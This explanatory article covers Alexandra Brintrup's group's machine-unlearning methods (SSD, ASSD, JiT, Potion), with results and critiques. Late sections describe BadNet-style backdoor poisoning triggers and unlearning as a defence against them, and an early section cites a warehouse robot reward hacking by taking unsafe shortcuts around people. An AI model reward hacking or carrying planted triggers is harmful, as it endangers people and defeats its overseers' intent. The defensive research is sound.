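# Alexandra Brintrup's research on machine unlearning and Selective Synaptic Dampening

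## Who Alexandra Brintrup is and what machine unlearning must achieve

Alexandra Brintrup is an engineer and AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, where she heads the Supply Chain AI Lab and is a professor of digital manufacturing. Most of her research concerns supply chains, including forecasting late deliveries, finding hidden dependencies between firms, and building software agents that coordinate purchasing. She has also co-authored work on machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen training data had never been used. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) introduced Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), a method for neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. SSD shrinks the parameters that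 matter far more to the unwanted data than to the training data as a whole, without retraining the model.

Brintrup trained as a manufacturing systems engineer. Her doctorate at Cranfield University was on genetic algorithms, which search for good solutions by varying and recombining candidates in imitation of natural selection. It dates from 2007, according to *Manufacturing*, a page from Pitch-In, an Internet of Things project whose manufacturing theme she led. According to the Institute for Manufacturing's *Professor Alexandra Brintrup*, she then worked as a quantitative analyst at the bank ABN AMRO, held a postdoctoral post in Cambridge on multi-agent systems, and studied supply chains as complex networks as a research fellow at Oxford. She lectured at Cranfield from 2012 to 2015 and joined Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing in 2016. According to a November biography from Maastricht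 University (2024), she also leads digital manufacturing at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and carried out the first empirical study of large-scale supply chains as complex adaptive networks.

Brintrup's supply chain lab works on unlearning partly because of privacy law and partly to remove harmful, manipulated or outdated information from a model without retraining it, according to the Institute for Manufacturing's *Fundamental AI*. Outdated information is the reason most specific to supply chains. The Cambridge Centre for Data-Driven Discovery's *Mr Stefan Schoepf* gives the example of a supplier that leaves a system in which many companies' software agents work together. The lab also builds systems in which several parties learn from common datasets, as the Institute for Manufacturing's *Supply Chain AI Lab* describes. A firm that withdraws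 from one of these may well want its data removed from the shared model as well as the shared database.

Credit for SSD belongs first to Jack Foster and Stefan Schoepf, two doctoral students in that lab. They contributed equally to the paper, according to a note on its first page. Brintrup is the last author, usually the position of the head of a research group. Foster's topics, according to the Cambridge Centre for Data-Driven Discovery's *Jack Foster*, include privacy and continual learning, which means teaching a model new tasks without wiping out the old ones. Schoepf worked in strategy consulting and at a start-up before joining the lab, and researches unlearning and cooperation among software agents.

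### Her public views on AI

Brintrup has written about the harm that fairly ordinary systems can do in factories and purchasing departments. In *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023), Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues follow a machine-learning system from data collection to deployment and assign 22 illustrative cases and 38 research questions to its stages. In one case, a composites producer deletes gender from the data behind a system for evaluating workers. The women at the plant tend to prefer day shifts, so the shift identifier still correlates with gender, which the analysts do not notice. In another, a camera system installed in a factory to enforce distancing during the Covid-19 pandemic ends up supplying data for a score of how likely each worker is to unionise. In a third, a warehouse robot is rewarded only for the items it moves, so it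 may learn to take unsafe shortcuts around people, a failure known as reward hacking.

Two of their concerns lead directly to unlearning. One is data poisoning, where an attacker plants bad examples in the training data. In their illustration, attackers corrupt a vision system that counts stock, and nobody notices until the inventory software has ordered parts that were already in stock. The other is drift, as when a new supplier's raw material is slightly different and a model that predicted machine failures well gets steadily worse.

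These cases are illustrations rather than documented incidents. In the version of *Trustworthy, responsible and ethical artificial intelligence in manufacturing and supply chains* that Cambridge University Press published in December 2025, Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues attribute them to expert knowledge and industry experience. They also write that the spread of AI has "rightfully" brought closer scrutiny, which should go beyond how well a system performs.

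The 2023 version favours ethical review boards, public reports on responsible AI, whistleblowing roles and rewards for good practice as remedies. Brintrup and colleagues warn that clashing regulatory standards might stifle progress, but that overly light regulation would leave companies free to build surveillance tools against unions. They mention the call by AI industry leaders for a six-month embargo on major releases but take no side. A search for statements by Brintrup on alignment or catastrophic risk found none.

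In a lecture reported in CARISCA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nudging Complex Supply Networks* (2024), Brintrup listed complacency, lack of accountability, cognitive atrophy and loss of data traceability among the pitfalls of AI. Traceability matters for machine unlearning because nobody can ask for data's influence to be removed from a model if they can't identify the data.

### The task

European data protection law gives people the right to have their data deleted. A company can easily delete a record from a database, but this doesn't change a model already trained on it. Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each batch of examples until the outputs fit the labels. Each record's contribution is spread across those adjustments and mixed with the contributions of all the others, so it can't be deleted like a row in a database. Large networks also memorise some individual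 examples, which can leave a trace strong enough for an outsider to detect.

Let D be the training data. The forget set, D_f, is the part whose influence should be removed, and the retain set, D_r, is the rest. The ideal outcome is the model that the same training procedure would have produced from D_r alone. Researchers can produce this model by retraining from scratch, and it is the standard against which they compare unlearned models. Because training involves chance, two retrained models will differ a little, so the comparison has to be statistical. Foster and colleagues use a definition that Ginart and colleagues proposed in 2019, which requires the unlearned model's outputs to have a distribution similar to those of a model that never trained on the forget set.

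An unlearning method has to make a model forget the chosen data, keep the model's performance on the retain set, and use little compute. Any two of these are easy to achieve together. Retraining from scratch forgets the data and keeps performance, but takes as much compute as full training. Leaving the model alone keeps performance and takes no compute, but forgets nothing. Setting every parameter to zero forgets the data with little compute, but also erases everything else the network has learned.

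Unlearning methods can require records or stored data as well as computing time. Some keep a log of which examples went into each training batch and how the parameters moved, so they can't be used on a model already trained without one. Others damage the model and then repair it by further training on the retain set, so the owner must store that data indefinitely. SSD needs the full training data only once, to compute a summary of it, and the owner can then discard the data.

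Fisher Forgetting, an older technique, can meet one of the three aims while missing the other two badly. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto published it in 2020, and like SSD it doesn't require retraining. It adds random noise to the model's parameters, with more noise for those that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set. When Foster and colleagues used it to remove the class "rocket" from an image classifier with 100 classes, accuracy on rockets fell to zero, as intended, but accuracy on everything else fell to 1.2%, compared with 72.8% for the retrained model. The procedure also took 28,744 seconds, while retraining took 1,805.

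### Three tests and what they measure

Foster and colleagues ran their experiments on image classification, which was then the most mature area of unlearning research. CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 are standard collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. CIFAR20 sorts the CIFAR100 pictures into 20 broader groups, so "rocket" becomes a kind of vehicle. PinsFaceRecognition has 17,534 pictures of 105 celebrities. The researchers used it in place of an older face collection that is no longer accessible. They trained ResNet18 networks, with about 11 million parameters, and Vision Transformers, with about 85 million.

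The forget set took three forms. In class unlearning, it was everything under one label, such as all the rockets in CIFAR100 or all the pictures of one celebrity. In subclass unlearning, it was one kind of thing within a broader label, such as the rockets among the vehicles in CIFAR20, and the label stayed in use. In random unlearning, it was 100 pictures chosen at random from CIFAR10. This last case is the closest to unrelated people each asking for their data to be deleted.

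For each form they recorded accuracy on the forget set and the retain set, the running time in seconds, and the result of a membership inference attack (MIA). The attack works because a network generally performs better on its training data than on new examples. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, learns to distinguish the model's outputs on known training data from its outputs on test data. It then labels each example in the forget set as training or test data. The MIA score is the share of the forget set labelled as training data.

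One would expect a good method to push that score, and the accuracy on the forget set, down to zero. The retrained model shows otherwise. These are the ResNet18 figures that Foster and colleagues report for the original model and for one retrained without the forget set:

| Forget set | Accuracy on it, original | Accuracy on it, retrained | MIA score, original | MIA score, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
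| Class: rocket (CIFAR100) | 80.9% | 0.0% | 93.4% | 1.0% |
| Subclass: rocket (CIFAR20) | 79.3% | 10.7% | 89.4% | 3.9% |
| Subclass: sea (CIFAR20) | 96.3% | 91.5% | 90.8% | 52.1% |
| 100 random images (CIFAR10) | 95.3% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 74.2% |

A model that never trained on the label "rocket" cannot give it, hence the zero in the first row. With subclasses, the retrained model's accuracy depends on what is left in the group. Few rockets look enough like the remaining vehicles to get the right label, but the sea evidently has a lot in common with the other landscapes that share its label, and the retrained model labels more than nine in ten seascapes correctly without having trained on any. The effect is stronger still for random images, because a classifier trained without a few pictures of ships still has thousands of others to learn from.

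The lowest score on the forget set does not mean the best forgetting. A model that does worse on that set than the retrained model does has over-forgotten. Foster and colleagues borrow an example from Chundawat and colleagues, who published a rival method in 2023: a model labels a Boeing aircraft as a mushroom. But the same model classifies other aircraft correctly, and a model that had never trained on that Boeing would not confuse it with a mushroom. An attacker can therefore tell from the error that somebody tampered with the model at this point. This is usually called the Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph made it famous.

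This happens in practice with an earlier method, Amnesiac, which gives the forget set random wrong labels and trains the network on them. On the sea images, it reduced accuracy to 46.8% and the MIA score to about 4%, compared with 91.5% and 52.1% for the retrained model. Chundawat and colleagues' own method, which trains the network to imitate an incompetent "teacher" on the forget set, reached an MIA score of zero on the same images. Someone who sees a classifier handle mountains and forests well but misjudge half the seascapes can guess what its owner removed. SSD also over-forgot here, with 75.4% accuracy and an MIA score of 21.8%, though that score was closer to the retrained model's than those of the other two methods.

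Foster and colleagues therefore define success as matching the retrained model's MIA score. This is a better target than zero, but a weak one for random images. The original ResNet18 is already within two points of the retrained model on both measures, so a method that changed nothing would pass almost perfectly. With the Vision Transformer, the attack labelled 91.8% of the random images as training data for the retrained model, which had not trained on them, and 90.8% for the original model, which had. Because the attack barely distinguishes these two models, its score is weak evidence that a third has forgotten the images. Foster and colleagues concede that the field has not settled what a good MIA score is, and they leave better measurement on random subsets to future work. The class and subclass results are stronger evidence because the original and retrained models' scores are far apart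 there.

In practice, a company with a real deletion request has no retrained model to compare with, because it wants to avoid the expense of training one. It has to choose a method's settings without that comparison.

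## How Selective Synaptic Dampening works and how to set it

SSD relies on an estimate of how much each parameter matters to a given set of data. For this importance, Foster and colleagues use the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which gives one number per parameter:

importance of θᵢ = average over the examples of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is the parameter, x an image, y its correct label and p(y | x) the probability that the network assigns to that label. The derivative measures how quickly the logarithm of this probability changes as the parameter changes. Squaring it keeps an increase for one image from cancelling a decrease for another. If a parameter has high importance for pictures of rockets, a small change to it would greatly alter how confidently the network recognises rockets.

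The full matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 121 trillion for ResNet18's 11 million. SSD keeps only the diagonal, which ignores how parameters matter jointly but needs only the first derivatives that ordinary training already computes. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the same kind of measure in 2017 for continual learning, to hold important parameters nearly in place while the network learned a new task. An exact calculation has to sum over every label the network could give, as *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* points out, so it takes a lot of computation when there are many labels. SSD instead uses the loss on the correct label, so it needs labelled data. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup removed this requirement in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*.

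### The rule

Foster and colleagues build their rule by correcting two simpler ones. The cruder one zeroes every parameter that has any importance to the forget set. The network would certainly forget that data, but it would also lose nearly everything else it had learned, because most parameters have some importance to the forget set.

A stricter rule zeroes a parameter only if its importance to the forget set is more than α times its importance to the retain set. The user chooses α, and a higher value spares more parameters. But the rule treats a parameter slightly over the threshold the same as one far beyond it. To protect performance on the retain set, the user has to raise α, and then too few parameters are zeroed for the network to forget.

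SSD shrinks the selected parameters instead. Let F be a parameter's importance to the forget set and T its importance to the full training data. If F is greater than αT, SSD multiplies the parameter by

β = min(λT / F, 1)

and otherwise leaves it alone. The user also chooses λ, and a higher value means gentler shrinking. The cap of 1 prevents a large λ from making a parameter grow.

The final rule compares the forget set with the full training data, whereas the stricter pruning rule compared it with the retain set. The retain set changes with every deletion request, but the owner can calculate T once after training, store it as one number per model parameter, and then discard the data. Each request then takes one pass through the forget set. The two comparisons give nearly the same answer as long as the forget set is a small part of the data.

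Suppose α is 10, λ is 1, and a parameter has a value of 0.8 and a full-data importance of 0.002. The threshold is 10 × 0.002 = 0.02. If the parameter's importance to the forget set is 0.015, its value stays at 0.8. If that importance is 0.05, SSD selects the parameter, β is 0.002 / 0.05 = 0.04, and the new value is 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032.

SSD shrinks parameters less gradually than the formula suggests. It selects a parameter only when F > αT, so T/F is below 1/α and β is always below λ/α. At these settings, every selected parameter loses more than 90% of its size, while one just under the threshold loses nothing. For the face collection, where Foster and colleagues set α to 50 and λ to 0.1, the loss is always above 99.8%. This is close to pruning, although the small remainder does seem to matter. In *Parameter-Tuning-Free Data Entry Error Unlearning with Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening*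 (2024), Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup searched over many settings for one class and found that λ had little effect unless it was exactly zero, when accuracy dropped markedly. They attribute the drop to dead neurons, which no longer contribute anything.

### Forgetting rockets

In the main demonstration, SSD removed the class "rocket" from a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR100 by changing 1.7% of the parameters. Accuracy on rockets fell to zero. Accuracy on the retain set fell from 76.27% to 74.54%, still nearly two points above the retrained model's. The MIA score fell to 2.20%, about one point above the retrained model's.

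The whole run took 120 seconds. Retraining took 15 times as long, and Fisher Forgetting about 240 times as long. All these times include loading the model and running the tests, which took about 111 seconds. SSD itself therefore needed roughly nine seconds, though times varied by about five seconds from run to run. In a similar experiment on CIFAR20, Foster and colleagues found that computing T accounted for 84% of SSD's own time. If T is already stored, another request on a network of this size should take a second or two.

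Fisher Forgetting uses the same kind of importance measure as SSD but performs much worse. Foster and colleagues attribute this to its lack of a selection step, since it adds noise to the whole model. It also did not forget reliably. On the rocket subclass in CIFAR20, its MIA score was 43.4%, compared with 3.9% for retraining and 10.8% for SSD.

Rockets were a favourable case, however, because Foster and colleagues chose their settings with 50 runs of an automated search on only "rocket" and one broader group of vehicles. They then used α = 10 and λ = 1 for every ResNet18 experiment on the CIFAR collections. The Vision Transformer needed an α of 5 for whole classes and 25 for subclasses.

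### Where fixed settings fail

With those settings, removing the class "baby" from the CIFAR100 ResNet18 cut accuracy on the retain set from 76.38% to 44.05%. With α doubled to 20, accuracy was 72.98%, and the network still recognised no babies. The only additional parameters spared by the higher threshold are those whose importance ratio F/T lies between 10 and 20, so shrinking them must have caused most of the damage and wasn't needed for forgetting.

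The Vision Transformer sometimes had the opposite problem and forgot too little. After SSD was used to remove lamps, the model still labelled 36.9% of them correctly. For electrical devices, one of the CIFAR20 groups, it labelled 53.5% correctly. A retrained model scores zero on both. Yet the MIA scores were 0.4% and 1.3%, lower than the retrained model's, so anyone relying on the attack alone would have wrongly concluded that the model had forgotten both classes.

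Both kinds of failure are easy to detect when the owner wants to remove a whole class. The owner can measure accuracy on held-out data, raise α if accuracy on the retained classes drops, and lower it if the model still predicts the unwanted label. This doesn't work for subclasses or scattered examples, because the right accuracy on the forget set is above zero but unknown.

The results for forgetting 100 random CIFAR10 images give little reason to use SSD rather than leave the model unchanged. On the ResNet18, SSD brought the MIA score no closer to the retrained model's. Accuracy on the retain set was 90.7% before SSD and averaged 88.7% after it, with a spread of more than three points between runs. Foster and colleagues point out that the forget set and the other data depend on largely the same parameters here, so SSD has few to select.

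SSD also has no mathematical guarantee that it removes anything, and Foster and colleagues say the same of every method they compared it with. They expect repeated requests to degrade the model eventually because SSD has no repair step, but they did not test how soon. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov tested this in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026), where they used SSD to make a small network forget nine of CIFAR10's ten classes one after another. Retain accuracy was 86.4% after the first request, 70.8% after the second and 56.0% after the ninth. The model retrained on the one remaining class scored 100%. Later requests also often failed to remove their target class. After the seventh request, to forget frogs, the network still labelled 98.2% of frogs correctly. Each request covered a tenth of the original data, so a series of smaller deletions would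 probably do less harm.

Hatami and colleagues also found severe damage from single requests. Averaged over five CIFAR100 classes, SSD reduced a ResNet18's retain accuracy from 59.65% to 31.90%, although a Vision Transformer lost only about two points. They were introducing a competing method. They also divided selected parameters by 1 + λF/T, but at their λ of 1 this shrinks parameters by almost the same amount as the original formula, so it can't explain the difference. Their standard α was 25, which should be more cautious than 10. A threshold that is safe for one trained network evidently may not be safe for another, even with the same architecture and images.

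### Weak attacks and hidden traces

Later work has undermined the kind of evidence the case for SSD rests on. Foster and colleagues used an attack that uses only the model's outputs, and methods can pass such tests very easily. *RULER* (2026) ran an output-level membership test on four methods across ten datasets, and all four passed at every forget-set size. One of them was plain fine-tuning, which is a little more ordinary training.

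Stronger attacks compare the unlearned model with retrained ones in more detail. A CIFAR10 network that has never trained on cars usually labels them as trucks. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, tests whether an unlearned network also scores cars as trucks. Retrained networks scored 89.6% of the cars as trucks. Networks unlearned with SalUn, which retrains only the parameters most sensitive to the forget set, did so for 5.2%, even though SalUn had come within four points of the retrained model on an ordinary attack. A second attack tries to tell an unlearned model's predictions from a retrained model's, so 50% accuracy would mean perfect unlearning. It was 97.5% accurate against SalUn and 67.7% accurate against the best of the twelve methods.

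Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny did not test SSD, so whether it would pass is unknown, and these results mean that its low MIA scores can't settle the question. SSD has no step that steers forgotten cars towards "truck", so whether they end up there depends on the remaining parameters.

Another criticism is that unlearning methods can leave information about the forgotten class in the network's inner layers. The last layer of a classifier adds a constant to each class's score. Lowering the constant for "cat" far enough stops the network from ever answering "cat", but the earlier layers still separate cats from everything else. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) describes methods that reduce accuracy on the forget set to zero, even though a simple classifier can still identify the class from the hidden layers. Hatami and colleagues, who included SSD in a similar comparison, report that the existing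 methods either kept more of the forgotten class's structure in the deep layers than a retrained network has, or distorted the classes they should have preserved.

Some structure in those layers is legitimate, because a network that has never trained on cats still learns about fur and ears from dogs, so its hidden layers will partly separate cats too. The fair comparison is again with a retrained model. For someone answering a deletion request, information left in the hidden layers may matter little if outsiders see only the outputs. It matters a great deal if the owner publishes the parameters, because anyone could then attach a new last layer and recover the class.

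### Letting the forget set choose the threshold

Schoepf and colleagues introduced Adaptive SSD (ASSD) to choose α. They fixed λ at 1, since it had made little difference, and tested how far α could vary before the results got worse. For the class "rocket" in CIFAR100, values from about 10 to 80 worked. When the same images were a subclass in CIFAR20, the range was about 5 to 25.

ASSD ranks all parameters by the ratio F/T and sets α at a percentile of that ranking:

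p = 100 − log(1 + 100 × size of forget set / size of training data)

Parameters above the p-th percentile are the ones it shrinks. The paper prints the ratio the other way up, as T/F, but this can't be what the authors intended. The selection rule compares F/T with α, and a high percentile of T/F would come from parameters that matter mostly to the rest of the data. Nor does the paper give the base of the logarithm, which changes how many parameters ASSD selects:

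| Forget set | p, natural log | Parameters shrunk | p, base-10 log | Parameters shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the data | 99.31 | 0.69% | 99.70 | 0.30% |
| 10% of the data | 97.60 | 2.40% | 98.96 | 1.04% |

In either base, ASSD shrinks about three and a half times as many parameters when the forget set is ten times as large. Schoepf and colleagues reason that similar examples share the parameters that memorise them, so forgetting every rocket takes fewer changes than forgetting each one separately. This assumption is plausible, but they support the formula only by experiment and do not derive it.

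ASSD prevents the worst failures on whole classes. After it removed "baby", the ResNet18 kept 76.10% accuracy on the retain set, compared with 44.05% under the original settings. The Vision Transformer could no longer recognize lamps or electrical devices. But retain accuracy is slightly lower in many of the other cases, such as 79.3% instead of 82.3% for the CIFAR20 group of natural scenes.

On the subclass "sea", ASSD left the ResNet18 with 34.20% accuracy on the forget set, compared with 91.47% for the retrained model and 75.35% for SSD. On the subclass "baby", accuracy fell to zero, compared with 80.03% for the retrained model. Schoepf and colleagues describe the "sea" results as stronger unlearning, but by the standard of the retrained model this is over-forgetting, and it is worse than SSD's. The formula for p depends only on the size of the forget set. Seascapes and rockets each make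 up 1% of the training pictures, so they get the same percentile, although the network can learn far more about the sea than about rockets from the remaining pictures.

### Unlearning wrong delivery records

Schoepf and colleagues developed ASSD for a supply-chain problem. People often enter delivery data by hand in spreadsheets, and a company may discover that some labels are wrong without knowing the right ones. Unlearning methods that train the network on random wrong labels are unsuitable here, because the orders are real and only their labels are false. If an order arrived early but was recorded as on time, unlearning should not train the model to treat it as late.

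The researchers used records from an e-commerce company selling clothing, sports goods and electronics, and trained networks to predict whether an order would arrive early, on time or late. They corrupted between 0.25% and 10% of the training labels at random and told ASSD which ones. For each of six error rates and three network sizes they ran 100 random scenarios, and they tested the networks on the most recent fifth of the orders. These are the average test accuracies for the largest network, which has five layers of 250 units:

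| Wrong labels | Trained with errors | Fine-tuned on clean data | After ASSD | Retrained without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 85.95% | 85.94% | 85.98% | 86.19% |
| 1% | 86.00% | 86.21% | 86.61% | 86.77% |
| 2.5% | 86.18% | 86.11% | 87.10% | 86.48% |
| 5% | 86.39% | 86.34% | 86.86% | 86.64% |
| 7.5% | 86.51% | 86.60% | 85.36% | 86.85% |
| 10% | 86.56% | 86.54% | 82.53% | 86.73% |

With up to 5% of labels wrong, ASSD improved on both the original network and one extra round of training on the clean data for all three network sizes, by at most about one percentage point. At 10%, the largest network lost four points, while the two smaller ones barely changed. Schoepf and colleagues attribute the losses to the number of changes needed without a repair step, and suggest that so many errors would in any case point to a fault in how the company collects its data.

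Oddly, ASSD beats retraining at 2.5% and 5%, even though retraining leaves out the errors entirely. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that retraining suffers from having less data, and that learning the errors first may make a network more robust. The second explanation fits the finding that networks trained with errors did slightly better on the test orders as the share of wrong labels rose, from 85.95% to 86.56% for the largest network. The first fits less well, because the largest network's accuracy after retraining does not fall as more records are left out.

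Another possibility is that the retrained networks were not as good as they could have been. At 2.5% errors, ASSD raised the largest network's accuracy on its own clean training data from 86.62% to 87.48%, while retraining reached 86.86%. Shrinking some of the parameters may have improved a poorly fitted network regardless of which records it was meant to forget. Applying ASSD to an equally large random set of correct records would test this, but the experiment did not include that control. A company that wants better forecasts can benefit from the gain whatever its cause. However, the gain is not evidence of more complete forgetting, because a network that had only forgotten the errors would match the retrained one.

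## Unlearning when labels, training data or part of the bad data are missing

SSD needs a label for every example in the forget set, one pass over the full training data, and a complete list of what to remove. Owners often lack at least one of these. Brintrup and her co-authors have published a label-free version of SSD, a method called Just in Time unlearning (JiT) that uses no data beyond the forget set, and two methods for cases where the owner has found only part of the corrupted data.

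### Without labels

A company may hold a catalogue of copyrighted images that it wants to remove from a model as a precaution, without having labels for them or even knowing whether the model trained on them. Foster and colleagues give this example in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*. SSD can't handle it, because its importance measure needs the correct labels. The label-free version measures how strongly the network's whole output reacts to a parameter:

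importance of θᵢ = average over the examples of | ∂‖f(x)‖² / ∂θᵢ |

Here f(x) is the network's list of scores for image x, and ‖f(x)‖² is the squared length of that list, which is the sum of the squared scores. If the output is (2, 1), the squared length is 5. If raising a parameter by 0.01 increases this to 5.03, the derivative is about 3, and the image contributes that amount to the parameter's average. Because the squared length is a single number, each image needs only one derivative calculation, rather than the hundred needed on CIFAR100 if each score were treated separately. Aljundi and colleagues devised the measure in 2018 for continual learning. The rest of SSD stays the same, including the pass over the full training data, and the running time is similar.

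The label-free version forgets whole classes about as well as SSD, and sometimes better. After it removed rockets from the CIFAR100 ResNet18, retain accuracy was 75.67%, compared with 74.54% for SSD. It also made the Vision Transformer forget lamps completely, which SSD had failed to do. It did worse on subclasses. It severely over-forgot seascapes, leaving the ResNet18 to label only 18.06% of them correctly, compared with 75.35% after SSD and 91.47% for the retrained model.

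The owner still has to choose the selection threshold α. For rockets, values from 5 to 25 worked well. At 1, retain accuracy fell to 16.87%, and at 50 the network still recognised 71.88% of the rockets. An owner without labels can't measure accuracy on the forget set, so incomplete forgetting is harder to notice. Comparing the network's predictions before and after unlearning would show that they had changed, but not whether the network had forgotten enough.

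### Without any other training data

An owner whose access to a dataset has expired, or who never planned for deletion requests, may have only the trained model and the examples to be forgotten. Chundawat and colleagues named this setting zero-shot unlearning in 2023. JiT, the method that Foster, Fogarty and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning*, propose for it, makes several copies of each forget example x, adds random noise ξ to each copy, and trains the network to reduce

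loss = average over the noisy copies of ‖f(x) − f(x + ξ)‖ / ‖ξ‖

Suppose the network's output is (0.9, 0.1) for the original image and (0.6, 0.4) for a noisy copy. The difference is (0.3, −0.3), with a length of about 0.424. If the noise has a length of 0.5, the loss is 0.424/0.5, or about 0.85. A training step changes the parameters to make the two outputs more alike, which makes the network's output smoother around that image.

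The February 2024 version of the paper justified this by Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 uses the same loss but justifies it by information gain, which is how much an example taught the model that it could not have inferred from other examples. One more picture of a black cat among a million teaches the model almost nothing, and the output is already nearly constant around that picture, so JiT changes little. An unusual example is more likely to lie near the boundary between two classes, where the output changes quickly. Reducing the loss there moves the boundary towards the example, and the network becomes less certain about it.

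Foster and colleagues make this argument for a single example and say that the effects of a larger forget set add up, but this is doubtful for a whole class. Each rocket image is easy to infer from the others, so each carries little information, yet a model that has never trained on any rockets can't recognise one. This may partly explain JiT's weakest result. After Foster and colleagues used JiT to remove rockets from a Vision Transformer with 100 classes, the network still recognised 51.9% of them, compared with 0% for the retrained model. The MIA score didn't show this failure, because at 4.3% it was close to the retrained model's 3.2%.

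JiT's results also depend on its settings. With rockets as a subclass of vehicles and different settings, JiT over-forgot. The Vision Transformer recognised no rockets, while the retrained model recognised 22.3%, and retain accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.2%. On random CIFAR10 images, JiT reduced the MIA score of VGG11, an older type of image network, from 70.1% to 64.2%. The retrained model scored 78.9%, so VGG11 was closer to the target before unlearning.

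In the largest test, on a Vision Transformer with about 300 million parameters trained on ImageNet photographs, JiT cut accuracy on the forget set from 100% to 10% and accuracy on the retain set from 86.0% to 83.6%. Boundary Shrinking, a zero-shot method that trains the network to give each forget example its nearest wrong label, left forget accuracy at 60% and retain accuracy at 85.9%. In a separate speed test, JiT was more than five times as fast as Boundary Shrinking. The ImageNet comparison didn't include a retrained model, so we can't tell whether 10% accuracy reflects the right amount of forgetting or far too much.

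Foster and colleagues advise caution when using JiT on networks with batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others processed with it. They restrict their claims to classifiers and offer no guarantee that JiT has removed an example's influence. They found that JiT can be sensitive to the learning rate and the amount of noise. For each type of forget set, they chose these settings with a 250-trial automated search on one class or subclass, then used them for the other classes or subclasses.

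The forgetting step is zero-shot but this search isn't, because checking whether a setting preserves performance requires data other than the forget set, which the owner supposedly doesn't have. An owner could tune JiT before giving up the data, or keep a small test set. Anyone else has to reuse settings chosen for another model or task, and these can vary widely. For forgetting whole classes, Foster and colleagues chose learning rates of 0.0003 for VGG11 and 1.5 for the Vision Transformer, a 5,000-fold difference. Their VGG11 settings did work when reused on celebrity faces. The network recognised only 1.9% of the forgotten person's pictures, and retain accuracy fell from 94.0% to 91.4%. SSD reduced retain accuracy to 55.8% on the same task.

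Stronger guarantees are possible for simpler models. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025), which uses the term "source-free" instead of "zero-shot", bounds the error for linear models with convex losses, where any local minimum is also a global minimum. The bound doesn't cover deep networks, because their losses aren't convex.

### With only some of the poisoned examples

A poison trigger is a pattern that an attacker plants in training data so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. In the BadNet attack, the attacker adds a small patch of white pixels to some training images and labels them all as the same class. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) gives the example of a patch that makes a driving system read a stop sign as a green light.

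Suppose the attacker poisoned 1,000 images and the owner finds 800. If the owner deletes those and retrains from scratch, the remaining 200 still pair the patch with the attacker's label. The patch looks the same every time, so 200 examples can be enough for the new network to learn to give that label to any image with the patch. Unlearning methods that repair the network by training on the remaining data have the same problem.

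The usual retrained model is therefore a poor standard here. Goel and colleagues, who called this problem corrective machine unlearning in 2024, instead measured how often a network gives the true label for test images containing the trigger, and how accurate it is on clean ones. SSD was the only method in their benchmark that had some success when much of the poisoned data had not been identified. It avoids relearning the trigger because it involves no further training. Its importance estimate for the full data includes the unidentified poisoned images, but at most 2% of the images were poisoned, so these had little effect on the average. However, SSD reduced clean accuracy by 5.68 percentage points on average and by up to 20 in the worst cases.

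Potion changes how SSD estimates importance and how it chooses α. SSD selects parameters by a ratio that is sensitive to errors. If a parameter's importance to the full data should be 0.001 but a noisy estimate gives 0.00001, the ratio is a hundred times too high, and SSD may shrink a parameter that the network needs. Potion uses the label-free measure with the length of the output, ‖f(x)‖, instead of its square. The derivative of the squared length is 2‖f(x)‖ times the derivative of the length, so squaring gives extra weight to images with large outputs. In a simulation with random outputs, Schoepf and colleagues found fewer extreme importance values with the length than with its square, cube or square root.

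The search for α then runs as follows:

1. Compute each parameter's importance to the known poison and to the full training data.
2. Choose a cautious α, shrink the few parameters it selects, and measure how often the network still gives the attacker's label for the known poisoned images.
3. If this rate is above 20% of its original value, lower α slightly and try again from the original parameters. Otherwise stop.

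Potion uses ASSD's formula to turn a forget-set size into a threshold. The total amount of poison is unknown, so Potion treats the size as adjustable and raises it by 10% at each step. The paper gives the starting value as 25 times the known poison's share of the data, but dividing by 25 would better fit the description of a cautious start.

The search stops at 20% rather than zero because about a tenth of the poisoned CIFAR10 images belong to the attacker's chosen class, and a network that no longer gives them that label has been damaged. Potion also ignores accuracy on the rest of the training data, because a fall could mean either that the network is damaged or that it now gives hidden poisoned images their true labels, which count as errors in the contaminated data.

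Schoepf and colleagues tested Potion on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 with between 0.2% and 2% of the images poisoned and between 10% and 100% of the poison known. The figures for poison removed are relative to a model retrained without any poison:

| Method | Poison removed | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 18.24% | 0.00 |
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.68% | +0.04 |
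| SSD, settings from Goel and colleagues' search | 83.41% | −5.68 |
| SSD, settings from Potion's search | 87.52% | −3.76 |
| Label-free SSD, settings from Potion's search | 92.49% | −2.62 |
| Potion | 93.72% | −1.41 |

Most of the improvement in poison removal comes from the search and the earlier label-free measure. Using the plain length instead of its square improves removal by only slightly more than one point, but nearly halves the damage. Potion took about 11 seconds on the CIFAR10 network, compared with 141 seconds for retraining.

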